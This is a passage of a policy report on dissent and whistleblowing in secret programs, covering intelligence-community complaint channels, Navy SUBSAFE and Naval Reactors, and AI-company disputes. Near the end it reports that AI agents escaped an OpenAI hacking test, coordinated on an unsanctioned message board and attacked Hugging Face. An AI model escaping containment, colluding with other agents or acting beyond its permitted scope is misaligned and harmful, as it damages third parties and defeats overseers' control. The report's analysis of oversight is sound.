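| 2010 | Intelligence authorization act | Creates an inspector general for the whole intelligence community and bans reprisal for complaints to that office |
| 2012 | Presidential Policy Directive 19 | Bans retaliatory personnel and clearance decisions, and provides for outside review panels |
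| 2014 | Intelligence authorization act | Writes these bans into statute and also protects disclosures to the congressional intelligence committees |
| 2018 | Surveillance reauthorization act | Extends the protection to contractors |
| March 2022 | Intelligence authorization act | Bans threats of reprisal and gives inspectors general sole authority to decide what is an urgent concern |
| December 2022 | Intelligence authorization act | Widens the definition of an urgent concern, which no longer has to involve classified information |

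Under Barack Obama's 2012 directive, employees who believe they have suffered reprisal must first ask their own agency to review the case. If that fails, they can ask the intelligence community's inspector general to convene a panel of three inspectors general, but that official can decline. Even if the panel sides with the employee, the agency head must consider its recommendation but can reject it.

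The 2014 statute did not give employees a right to sue. An agency also escapes liability if it shows by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it would have taken the same action anyway. Nuclear contractors must meet a much harder test under Section 211.

The law protects staff from reprisal for a wider range of reports than they can send through the urgent concern route. It protects those who tell a supervisor, among others, about what they reasonably believe is illegality, mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The urgent concern route covers only serious or flagrant problems with an intelligence activity, false statements to Congress, and reprisal for reporting an urgent concern. An engineer who tells a supervisor that a secret system could kill people is therefore protected, at least on paper, but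 may have no right to send the warning to Congress through the urgent concern route.

Neither set of rules covers someone who gives classified information to the press or a foreign government. Both also exclude personal grievances, management disagreements and policy disputes. The definition of an urgent concern excludes "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters," which would clearly have ruled out Szilard's petition. It is less clear whether a technical warning would be excluded, because a manager can describe almost any argument about acceptable risk as a policy dispute.

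### From complaint to Congress

An urgent concern complaint is supposed to proceed as follows:

1. Someone who intends to inform Congress submits a written complaint to an inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether it is an urgent concern and appears credible.
3. If it is both, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency. The community-wide inspector general sends it to the director of national intelligence, who coordinates all 18 agencies and offices.
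4. The agency head or director has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
5. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the complainant can contact the committees directly, but must first give notice and follow the agency head's or director's instructions on security.

A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within 21 days. A complaint that does not appear credible can take far longer, because the law sets no deadline for the security instructions in step five. Until the instructions arrive, the complainant can lawfully tell the committees that a complaint exists and when it was filed, but not what is in it.

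Courts are unlikely to help, because the statute bars judicial review of officials' actions under this process. The executive branch can also black out parts of a complaint before Congress sees it. Presidents have claimed constitutional authority to limit what classified information Congress receives, and the whistleblower laws have not settled whether they have it.

The definition of an urgent concern can also be an obstacle. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026) includes a flowchart in which a complaint that is urgent but not credible can still go to Congress, but one that is not urgent cannot. DeVine thinks Congress wanted both kinds of complaint to have a route to it. Michael Atkinson, a former inspector general, wrote in 2019 that directors had previously allowed complaints to go to Congress even when they were not urgent concerns.

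Whether a complaint is urgent should depend on what the complainant alleges, and whether it is credible should depend on the evidence. But between October 2025 and March 2026, Inspector General Christopher Fox ruled that two complaints were not urgent concerns partly because the evidence was weak. One had no corroborating records, and he thought the other complainant was speculating about motives. On the narrower reading, both complainants could have gone to Congress if he had called their complaints urgent but not credible. The 2022 amendment, which was meant to protect inspectors general from interference, leaves no other official with the authority to correct such a ruling.

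Fourteen days is also little time to collect evidence. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community is legally entitled to direct access to any relevant information, however compartmented, but it lacks the technical means to open most records outside the director's own office. It often has to request them from the part of an agency it is investigating, sometimes from the people under investigation. An agency could therefore weaken a complaint by answering slowly. The office reported substantive delays in getting information during those six months, and in one of the two cases that Fox ruled not urgent, more evidence arrived after the 14 days had passed.

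### Department of the Navy v. Egan

An agency can remove an employee who complains by revoking their security clearance and then dismissing them for not having one. The Supreme Court made these revocations very hard to challenge in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

Thomas Egan was a laborer at a submarine repair base in Washington State where every job required a security clearance. The Navy denied him one because of his criminal record and past drinking, then removed him from his job. He was not a whistleblower. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, and the parties disputed whether the board could examine the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance.

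By five votes to three, the Court ruled that the board could not decide whether the Navy had been right to deny Egan a clearance. The board could still check whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether it had followed its procedures and whether it could have moved him to a job that didn't need one. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about someone's future behavior, which outsiders are badly placed to second-guess. He added that nobody has a right to a clearance and that officials in doubt should deny one. The board that judged Oppenheimer had applied much the same standard.

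Lower courts have since relied on *Egan* to reject claims that an agency revoked a clearance to discriminate or retaliate. The Supreme Court did allow Congress to make exceptions, and the 2014 statute forbids retaliatory revocations. But it also bars judicial review and requires the officials who hear appeals to give "utmost deference" to the agency's view of the threat to national security.

Losing a clearance generally ends an intelligence career. Almost every job in the field requires one, including jobs with contractors, and a new employer's security office will learn of the revocation. Much of what the person knows may be too secret to describe in an interview. The 2014 statute lets employees stay employed by the government during an appeal where practicable, but they cannot do classified work. The appeal may take years, and an expert's knowledge may be out of date by the end.

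### The 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In 2025 a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, stalled for months because nobody gave the complainant security instructions, which Gabbard was responsible for providing. Bill Pulte became acting director in June 2026, according to Reed (2026), in *Pulte takes over as acting DNI as bipartisan lawmakers question his qualifications*.

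The complainant, an intelligence employee whose name is not public, alleged that, for political purposes, distribution of a highly classified report had been restricted and an agency's legal office had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department. CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals* describes the underlying intelligence as an intercepted call about a person close to President Trump. Analysts could not tell whether the callers were gossiping or deliberately spreading false information. Andrew Bakaj, the complainant's lawyer, said the complainant accused Gabbard of taking a paper copy to the White House chief of staff and telling the National Security Agency (NSA) to send the details only to her instead of distributing a report as usual.

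Whistleblower Aid (2026), the legal organization where Bakaj works, set out a chronology in a letter to Gabbard's general counsel. The complainant filed a one-page complaint in mid-April 2025, leaving out compartmented information because they did not know who would read it. Investigators then asked for the underlying evidence, and the complainant finished submitting it on May 21.

On June 4, the last of the 14 days, Acting Inspector General Tamara Johnson concluded that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she could not determine whether they appeared credible. On June 6, the complainant asked to contact Congress, and Johnson's counsel requested security instructions from Gabbard's office the same day. On June 9, after receiving new evidence, Johnson found that the first allegation did not appear credible, but she still could not assess the second.

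Johnson's new finding did not affect the complainant's right to go to Congress, and the inspector general's office asked for the instructions at least once a month. Whistleblower Aid says nobody told the complainant about the finding until February 2026, although the law requires notice of actions on a complaint within three days.

Gabbard approved the complaint's release to Congress on January 30, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. In early February, more than eight months after the complainant finished submitting it, Fox's office hand-carried the complaint to the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two intelligence committees). Much of the text was blacked out, and the lawmakers could not take notes and had to return it after reading.

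Fox, who had become inspector general the previous fall, blamed the delay on the complexity of the classification, a 43-day government shutdown and the wait for the Senate to confirm new officials. In a letter quoted by KRDO, he called the intelligence report the "most sensitive to date" in any urgent concern complaint his office had received. But he mentioned a 2020 complaint that officials had carried to Congress by hand, so a way of delivering such material already existed.

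Accounts of what Gabbard knew are hard to reconcile. A letter from Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, cites her explanation that her acting general counsel never told her she needed to provide instructions (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). She said in early February that she had first seen the complaint two weeks earlier, but according to Fox's timeline, he discussed it with her in early December. These statements could both be true if she discussed the complaint without reading it. But Whistleblower Aid had also addressed a written request for instructions to her on November 21 and sent it through the inspector general.

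The complaint itself is open to doubt. Johnson was a career official who had also served under President Biden, so her finding on the first allegation is hard to dismiss as loyalty to Gabbard. Newsday (2026) reported that Fox, a former Gabbard aide, told lawmakers he would probably not have considered the matter an urgent concern. He still let Johnson's ruling stand. The Republican chairs of both intelligence committees agreed that the complaint was not credible.

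Gabbard's office denied wrongdoing. A spokesperson said all of Gabbard's actions were "fully within her legal and statutory authority," according to Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint*. Her press secretary called the complaint "completely baseless" but said Gabbard supported whistleblowers' right to go to Congress, according to PBS's *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*.

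In practice the complainant still could not do so. Gabbard's general counsel warned Bakaj in February that he or his client could face criminal charges if they improperly revealed classified material in a briefing to Congress, Newsday reported. On February 24, Warner and Himes wrote that Gabbard had still not provided the instructions. They had also asked for the underlying intelligence report, but her office refused, citing executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep certain communications confidential. Warner and Himes called this unprecedented and asked whether the president had invoked the privilege.

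The inspector general's independence was also in dispute. On May 9, 2025, between the first complaint and the final submission, Gabbard placed Dennis Kirk, an adviser who continued to report to her, in the inspector general's office. Her press secretary said he was part of a transition team and had found evidence of politicization there. No public evidence shows that Kirk influenced this case, but staff with a complaint about the director had good reason to wonder who would read it.

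Even if the complaint was unfounded, this was a poor way to handle it, because the committees could have examined it in the summer of 2025 and perhaps dismissed it. Instead, Warner said in February 2026 that he had seen it but could not judge its credibility because so much was missing.

### The 2019 Ukraine complaint

An earlier complaint reached Congress much faster, despite White House resistance. In August 2019 an intelligence employee alleged that President Trump had pressed Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. Atkinson, then inspector general, found within 14 days that the complaint was urgent and appeared credible. On August 26 he sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire.

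White House lawyers told Maguire that executive privilege covered much of the complaint. On September 3 the Justice Department advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the president was not part of the intelligence community and his call was not an intelligence activity. Maguire therefore did not forward it within the required seven days. But Atkinson used his authority to tell the committees that he and Maguire had an unresolved dispute. Maguire sent Congress the complaint on September 25, after the White House released its record of the call. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him the following February.

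Atkinson considered the complaint credible and told Congress that it was being held back. In 2025 Johnson had doubts, and her office kept pressing Gabbard's lawyers privately. The route to Congress seems to work best when an inspector general is willing to oppose the director openly. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020, as any inspector general considering the same step today would know. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general.

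Gabbard attacked Atkinson's work in April 2026, two months after the dispute over her own case became public. The ODNI press release *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump* (2026) accuses him of relying on second-hand testimony. He had interviewed four people, including two character references, and had not requested the record of the call. Gabbard also accused him of ignoring the Justice Department's advice. According to the release, the complainant had failed to tell investigators about an earlier contact with Democratic committee staff.

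The last point is a fair criticism, since investigators had asked who else knew about the complaint and needed a complete answer to judge possible bias. The others are weaker. The law required Atkinson to decide within two weeks only whether the complaint appeared credible. People who report wrongdoing at the top will often have heard about it from someone else. The White House's own record also showed Trump asking Zelensky to look into Biden.

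Three days after the press release, Warner (2026), in *Warner Statement on Gabbard’s Criminal Referral of Lawful Whistleblower*, condemned Gabbard for referring a whistleblower for criminal prosecution and said the referral appeared to be retaliation. He did not say which whistleblower, but the timing suggests the 2019 complainant. If so, someone who had complained through the official channel faced possible prosecution more than six years later. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and clearance revocations are teaching intelligence staff that they must stay silent to keep their jobs.

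### How often complaints succeed

According to a 2018 Daily Beast article, staff of the community-wide inspector general examined 190 allegations of reprisal at six intelligence agencies for a draft report that the government never published. The agencies had ruled for the whistleblower in only one case, which took 742 days. Some of the other 189 allegations may have been false, because some employees facing dismissal for good reasons will blame an earlier complaint. But the draft found that the agencies' weak procedures were leaving whistleblowers unprotected, and a success rate of about half a percent is hard to explain by false claims alone.

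GAO studied six intelligence inspectors general in 2020. Over two years, they had received 5,794 complaints of all kinds and opened 960 investigations. The average time to finish an investigation ranged from 113 to 410 days across the offices. The 87 unfinished cases had been open for an average of 589 days. Waiting that long would be hard for anyone who had lost a clearance, and a warning about an immediate danger could easily be investigated too late.

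The most recent figures, for October 2025 to March 2026, come from Fox's office. It received 318 complaints, of which seven were submitted as urgent concerns. None of the seven went to Congress:

| Outcome | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Not an urgent concern | 3 |
| Complainant not eligible to use the process | 2 |
| Withdrawn | 1 |
| Still open | 1 |

Some of these decisions look reasonable. One of the three non-urgent complaints was about the handling of an individual discrimination case, which belonged elsewhere. Seven cases are also too few to establish a pattern.

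In the same period the office completed six reprisal investigations and upheld one complaint in part. The employee in that case alleged having to work without pay and being denied two promotions in retaliation for a disclosure. The investigation ended with one recommendation to management. Another 28 requests for outside review panels were still under evaluation.

Some complainants do win. Bakaj worked for the CIA's inspector general until 2014, when the agency put him on leave and suspended his clearance after he cooperated with an outside inquiry into his office. He resigned, and about five years later Department of Homeland Security investigators concluded that officials had retaliated against him. In 2016, according to POGO, an outside panel found that the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, had retaliated against a whistleblower. The NSA's director moved to dismiss Ellard, who appealed.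 In both cases, the people found to have retaliated worked in offices that were supposed to protect whistleblowers.

Most of these cases concern misconduct, but John Reidy's is closer to a safety warning. Reidy was a contractor who helped manage the CIA's informants in Iran, and in 2008 he began warning of a serious flaw in how the agency communicated with its sources. His employer dismissed him in 2011, citing a conflict of interest with his own business, while he maintained that it was retaliation. Yahoo News reported in 2018 that Iran and China had penetrated the CIA's communication system and that dozens of informants had died. The worst losses came years after Reidy first raised the problem, and the CIA did not fix it in time to prevent them.

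### The case for narrow channels and the cost of leaving them

The government has good reasons to limit who hears a complaint. Someone who reads one intelligence report may not know which detail would expose an informant or a method of interception, and officials cannot make a fact secret again once a newspaper has printed it. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said during the Gabbard dispute that leaks "could significantly harm national security." There is also a case for excluding policy disputes, since otherwise any official who lost an argument inside the government could reopen it in Congress by filing a complaint.

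These reasons better justify requiring secure rooms and cleared readers than delaying a complaint for months. Showing a complaint to eight members of Congress who already receive the country's most sensitive briefings adds little risk. DeVine also points out that staff who distrust the official process may be more likely to leave wrongdoing unreported or to take classified information outside that process. A slow channel could therefore cause some of the leaks the government is trying to prevent.

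Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, first used official channels to object that the agency was spending heavily on a surveillance system called Trailblazer after rejecting a cheaper one with better privacy protections. He told his superiors and congressional investigators, and helped the Pentagon's inspector general with an inquiry that several former colleagues had requested. The inspector general's report, finished in 2004, supported important parts of their criticism, but the public saw only a heavily censored version years later. The NSA eventually abandoned Trailblazer.

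Drake then contacted a reporter at the Baltimore Sun. He has always said he gave her only unclassified information. FBI agents raided his home in 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, including five under the Espionage Act for keeping secret documents. He faced up to 35 years in prison. The case collapsed shortly before trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, misusing a government computer. The judge gave him a year's probation and criticized the government for putting him through years of uncertainty. By then Drake had lost his career and was working in an Apple store.

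Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a huge number of classified documents in 2013. They revealed, among other things, that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorized that program, and Congress ended it in that form the same year. But Snowden also took many documents about foreign intelligence that had nothing to do with Americans' privacy, and officials say their exposure did serious damage. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, which has no exception for disclosures in the public interest, and he has lived in Russia since.

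Snowden says he raised his concerns with colleagues and supervisors first. The NSA has said it found only an email in which he asked a legal question. In 2014, two years before the panel's finding against him, Ellard said Snowden could have come to him. The 1998 law covered contractors, so Snowden could have filed a complaint under it. But Obama's directive did not mention contractors, and Congress did not specifically protect them from reprisal until 2018.

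## Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE: strict safety inside secret military programs

Two US Navy programs make objecting part of how they approve technical work, whereas the intelligence agencies' channels handle complaints raised outside the normal course of work. SUBSAFE is meant to keep water out of submarines, and Naval Reactors is responsible for the nuclear reactors that power them. Admirals run both programs, and much of the technical detail is secret. Yet no submarine with a SUBSAFE certificate has ever sunk, and Naval Reactors has never had a reactor accident. The two programs are the best evidence that safety staff can be heard despite rank and secrecy, although outsiders know much more about the programs' procedures than about the arguments inside them.

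### The loss of Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States. All 129 people aboard died, including 17 civilians. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best guess at what happened. A pipe joint failed and let seawater into the engine room, where spray short-circuited electrical equipment. The reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice had probably blocked the air pipes.

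The shipyard already had evidence that Thresher's silver-brazed joints were poor. About 3,000 of them were exposed to full sea pressure. During the ship's last maintenance period, inspectors used a new ultrasonic method to check 145 of these joints, as many as they could without delaying the ship, and found that 14 percent were substandard. At that rate, about 400 of the unchecked joints would have been substandard too.

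Some specialists dispute the Navy's account. Bruce Rule, who analyzed underwater sound recordings for the Navy, argued that an electrical failure came first and that the flooding began only when the hull collapsed. Outsiders could not easily judge, because most of the inquiry's records stayed secret until James Bryant, a retired submarine captain, sued for their release and the Navy began publishing them in 2020. SUBSAFE makes sense on either account because it covers both a submarine's pipes and its ability to return to the surface.

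### What SUBSAFE certifies, and who can refuse

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after Thresher sank. The program deliberately covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out and those that let it recover from flooding. Other offices deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

SUBSAFE certification depends on "objective quality evidence," the Navy's term for written records, such as weld forms and pressure-test results, signed by the people who did the work. If the records for a part are missing, the Navy has no basis for certifying it, however good the work was. On the night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, missing data counted against the engineers who wanted to wait.

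Three offices in the Naval Sea Systems Command have to agree:

| Office | Responsibility | Limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Program manager | Building or overhauling the submarine on time and within budget | Cannot waive a SUBSAFE requirement |
| Technical authority | Setting the requirements and ruling on exceptions | Does not run the program's schedule or budget |
| Submarine safety and quality assurance | Auditing the work and the records | Does not set the technical requirements |

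The program manager presents the evidence to a senior official with representatives of the other two offices present. Any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved. The official must also check that the participants have discussed and settled any dissenting opinions. This review happens once before sea trials and again before the submarine can operate without restrictions. If the crew or a shipyard later misses a required inspection, the Navy can forbid the submarine to submerge.

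NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), which came out of exchange visits that began before Columbia was lost, summarizes the budget arrangement as "no certification, no submarine." A manager who is short of money can't save any by skipping the review. The safety office and the managers of new submarines also report to the head of the Navy by separate paths. The separation was weaker for submarines already in service, whose managers belonged to the same directorate as the safety office. In the surface fleet, by contrast, expired certifications rarely kept a destroyer in port.

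### The loss record and why Scorpion is separate

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years. Since then it has lost only USS Scorpion. J. Clarke Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the program's oversight committee, confirmed that no certified submarine had been lost in SUBSAFE's first 50 years.

The comparison with losses since 1915 somewhat overstates the program's effect, because 13 of the 16 submarines sank by 1944, when the technology was cruder. From 1945 to 1963 the Navy lost three, about one every six years. Even at that rate, it would have lost about ten more by now. Better designs and navigation probably prevented some of those losses, so SUBSAFE may not account for the whole difference. But the program has had at least one hard test, in 2005, when USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor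 died, but the pressure hull held and the crew brought the submarine to the surface.

Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Sullivan counts it separately because it had no SUBSAFE certificate and because the evidence suggests a cause that the program would not have prevented. The first reason is fair for judging whether certification works. But Scorpion had no certificate partly because the Navy had postponed the required work so that the submarine could return to sea sooner, with a limit on its diving depth in the meantime. The second reason is weaker, since the Navy's inquiry never established the cause and specialists still argue over theories such as a torpedo accident or a battery explosion. Scorpion's loss is therefore not evidence against certification, but it shows that the Navy could still let a submarine sail without a certificate because of schedule pressure.

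### Drift that auditors caught

Discipline in SUBSAFE was slipping by the mid-1980s. The Navy ordered an evaluation of the program in 1984 and set up the independent safety office the next year. The office's auditors found discrepancies, and a series of equipment failures raised more doubts. A group of senior experts then reviewed the whole program, a review made more urgent by the Challenger accident. According to Sullivan, they found complacency "fostered by past success", and people who had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements.

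This was normalization of deviance, and the Navy found it without losing a submarine. NASA and the surface fleet had outside critics too, but SUBSAFE's auditors worked inside the secret program and could compare the records with the hardware. The Navy still trains its submarine staff against complacency every year, using a video about Thresher and a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

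### How Naval Reactors hears bad news

Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. He held positions in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so he could reach the top of the government through either one. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan preserved the arrangement by executive order, and Congress later wrote it into law (Bowman (2003), in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*). Frank Bowman, then the director, told the Senate that he had direct access to the secretaries of the Navy and of energy (Bowman (2000), in *Statement of Admiral Frank L. Bowman*). The director is a four-star admiral who serves an eight-year term, twice as long as a president's. The term was still eight years in 2024, when the director described himself as in his first year (Houston (2024), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*).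 A director who expects to stay that long is likely to still be in the job when a shortcut causes trouble.

Naval Reactors is unusually flat. NASA (2003) counted 25 people at headquarters who reported directly to the director, with generally no more than two technical levels below them. The heads of field offices and the main contractors spoke to him privately at least every two weeks. Ship captains wrote to him every quarter, or every month during maintenance. Anyone who wanted to hide a problem had to assume somebody else would report it. Bowman told Congress that he heard about safety issues as they happened, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

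Disagreement follows a set procedure:

1. The responsible engineer writes a letter setting out a proposed decision and sends it to every specialist who needs to agree. The director gets a pink copy at once and can put the letter on hold.
2. Each specialist checks the proposal from the point of view of their own field, and then as a whole.
3. If the engineers can't agree, their section heads try to settle the matter.
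4. If that fails, those who still disagree write a dissent.
5. The director discusses the proposal and the dissent with them, then decides or orders more analysis.

During Columbia's last flight, Rodney Rocha had to choose whether to send an angry email over his superiors' heads, and he decided not to. At Naval Reactors, an engineer in his position would have been asked to agree to the decision, and if he refused, he would have had to write a dissent. The contractors' laboratories must also record dissenting views in their recommendations, explain why they rejected those views, and reach their conclusions without first finding out what headquarters wants.

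Managers have a duty to look for objections when nobody offers any. Rickover wanted his staff to be able to argue forcefully for views they opposed, and to put important arguments in writing because weak ones are easier to spot on paper. Since 1996 the program has run a three-hour seminar on Challenger, based partly on Vaughan's book. The seminar teaches engineers to voice disagreement and managers to seek it out, and more than 5,000 people had taken it by 2003. Submariners also learn "forceful backup", which means correcting a mistake whatever the rank of the person making it.

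Naval Reactors has a reactor safety section, but unlike SUBSAFE's safety office, it has no veto. Bowman wanted safety to be every engineer's job and feared that a separate office would let other engineers stop worrying about it. The contracts support this approach, since in 2003 the main contractors received a fixed fee with no bonuses. One of them was a subsidiary of Bechtel, which had a large fee at stake when Tamosaitis raised his concerns at Hanford.

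Most of the technical requirements are classified, but some outsiders can check the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews the secret safety analyses for new designs. In the early 1990s, GAO spent 14 months examining the program's laboratories and sites with full access and found no significant deficiencies.

But Naval Reactors, like the agency that ran Rocky Flats, regulates its own work. Its contractors' employees also lack the protection from reprisal that section 211 gives other nuclear workers. Dissent there depends heavily on custom and on the director. Every unresolved dispute goes to the director, so the procedure works only if the director listens, and Rickover was notorious for bullying people in interviews.

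### What the Columbia board admired

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) presented both programs as examples for NASA. It praised SUBSAFE for granting few waivers and for keeping technical decisions away from managers responsible for cost and schedule. It praised Naval Reactors for having multiple routes for reporting problems, insisting on hearing minority opinions and recording the reason for every technical requirement.

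Much of this praise relied on the Navy's own account of itself. Sullivan said that in nearly all of the exchange with NASA up to then, the Navy had been describing its own practices. GAO's inspection is stronger evidence, but it covered health, safety and the environment, and did not measure how often dissenters prevailed. No public figures show how many dissents reach the director or how many change a decision.

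The safety record is also indirect evidence. By 2003 Naval Reactors had accumulated 5,400 reactor-years of operation without an accident, which is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one accident every 1,800 reactor-years. Rank and secrecy alone did not produce this record. An Army reactor in Idaho exploded in 1961 and killed three men, and the Soviet navy, which was more secretive, had several serious reactor accidents.

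### Cheating and false test results

Both programs rely on people to record their work honestly, and some have not. In 2007 an inspection found that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped required checks of the reactor's cooling water for more than a month and falsified the records.

A larger case emerged in February 2014 at the Navy's nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina, where sailors had been sharing the answers to an exam for supervising a reactor plant's crew. The Navy learned of the cheating when a sailor who was offered the answers reported it. Investigators found that it had gone on for at least seven years, and the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors. The program had selected them carefully and taught them to put integrity first, yet for years nobody who knew about the cheating stopped it.

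In the most serious known case for SUBSAFE, Elaine Thomas, the head metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel between 1985 and 2017. This steel made up about half of the castings the foundry produced for Navy submarines. A colleague who was preparing to take over her job noticed that someone had altered the test records. The foundry's owner, Bradken, told the Navy but at first wrongly suggested that there had been no fraud. Bradken paid $10.9 million in 2020 to settle the case, and a judge sentenced Thomas to two and a half years in prison in 2022. Prosecutors did not claim that any hull had failed, but the Navy had to spend heavily to make sure the submarines were safe.

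Thomas told investigators that she had passed some samples because she thought it was stupid to require a test at −100°F. Engineers can challenge a requirement or ask for an exception, but falsifying a record prevents anyone from debating the requirement. An audit that only compares paperwork with requirements also won't detect the falsification, which is a serious weakness when certification depends on records. Repeating a sample of the tests in another laboratory might have exposed her decades earlier.

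The sailor in Charleston and the metallurgist in Tacoma both reported problems, and their organizations acted. But the problems had lasted seven years in Charleston and 32 in Tacoma before someone found and reported them.

### What the success depended on

The Navy's programs had several advantages that frontier AI lacks, including a stable technology. Naval Reactors had developed 27 plant designs by 2003, but it worked with the same few suppliers for decades and avoided changing a design without a clear benefit. AI companies release new models several times a year, so a safety rule may be out of date before anyone has learned whether it works.

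The submarine programs also have measurable standards. An inspector can test a weld against a written limit, and a safety office can refuse to certify a submarine without the result. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for whether an AI model will behave safely in situations its testers did not foresee. A safety office could still demand the model's test records, but complete records would prove much less than they do for a submarine.

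AI also has no comparable operating history. SUBSAFE revised its criteria 37 times in its first 11 years, and Naval Reactors could learn from small faults over thousands of reactor-years. Its staff reported minor errors so they could correct the causes before a major accident. AI developers can collect near misses too, but they don't yet know which small failures come before large ones.

Naval Reactors did not begin with these advantages. In 1948 nobody had built a reactor for a submarine. Rickover's engineers tested a full-size prototype on land in Idaho before the first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, went to sea under nuclear power in 1955. They were strict about safety while the technology was new, though they could at least describe a reactor failure and calculate how close they were to one.

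The easiest advantage of Naval Reactors to copy would be its single accountable head. AI development in the United States has no such person because competing companies each make their own decisions, but a law could create one for a government program. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, Houston (2026) says that he still personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, as Rickover did, and that his program is responsible for reactors from design to disposal. The head of an AI program with a similarly long term and broad responsibility would have good reason to listen to warnings. But if that person also had to beat a rival to a more powerful model, they would be in charge of both safety and the schedule.

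## Dissent at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Safety researchers at private AI companies have more freedom to object than anyone had at Los Alamos or Rocky Flats. They can quit and explain why in a magazine, join a competitor or sign a petition, usually without risking prison. A classified program would remove some of these options, so the companies' record since 2024 is a baseline for judging such a program. If the companies ignore or punish warnings, official secrecy can't be the reason.

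### Non-disparagement terms and the "right to warn" letter

Until 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pressed departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its researchers, refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after journalists covered the story, while the law offered him little help. In Hirschman's terms, employees who wanted to combine exit with voice risked losing their equity.

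In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. They asked companies to stop using agreements that silence criticism about risk, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the signatories feared did not involve breaking the law.

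OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and its own safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both were internal, so the reply did not address the request for an outside route. Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI had felt a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was fit to publish.

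OpenAI had also dismissed a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, that spring. According to his account, summarized in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had warned board members about weak security, and the company then dismissed him for sharing a planning document with outside researchers, a normal practice at the time. OpenAI denied that his warnings were the reason. Two years later, it had a similar dispute with three more safety researchers.

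### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that can carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

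Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped with the Hugging Face investigation. On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and added details on social media, which NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes. Each described a different dispute:

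| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak, technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
| Balesni, who worked on agreements between companies to keep AI models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared intellectual property |
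| Wang, who co-led work on safety cases | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

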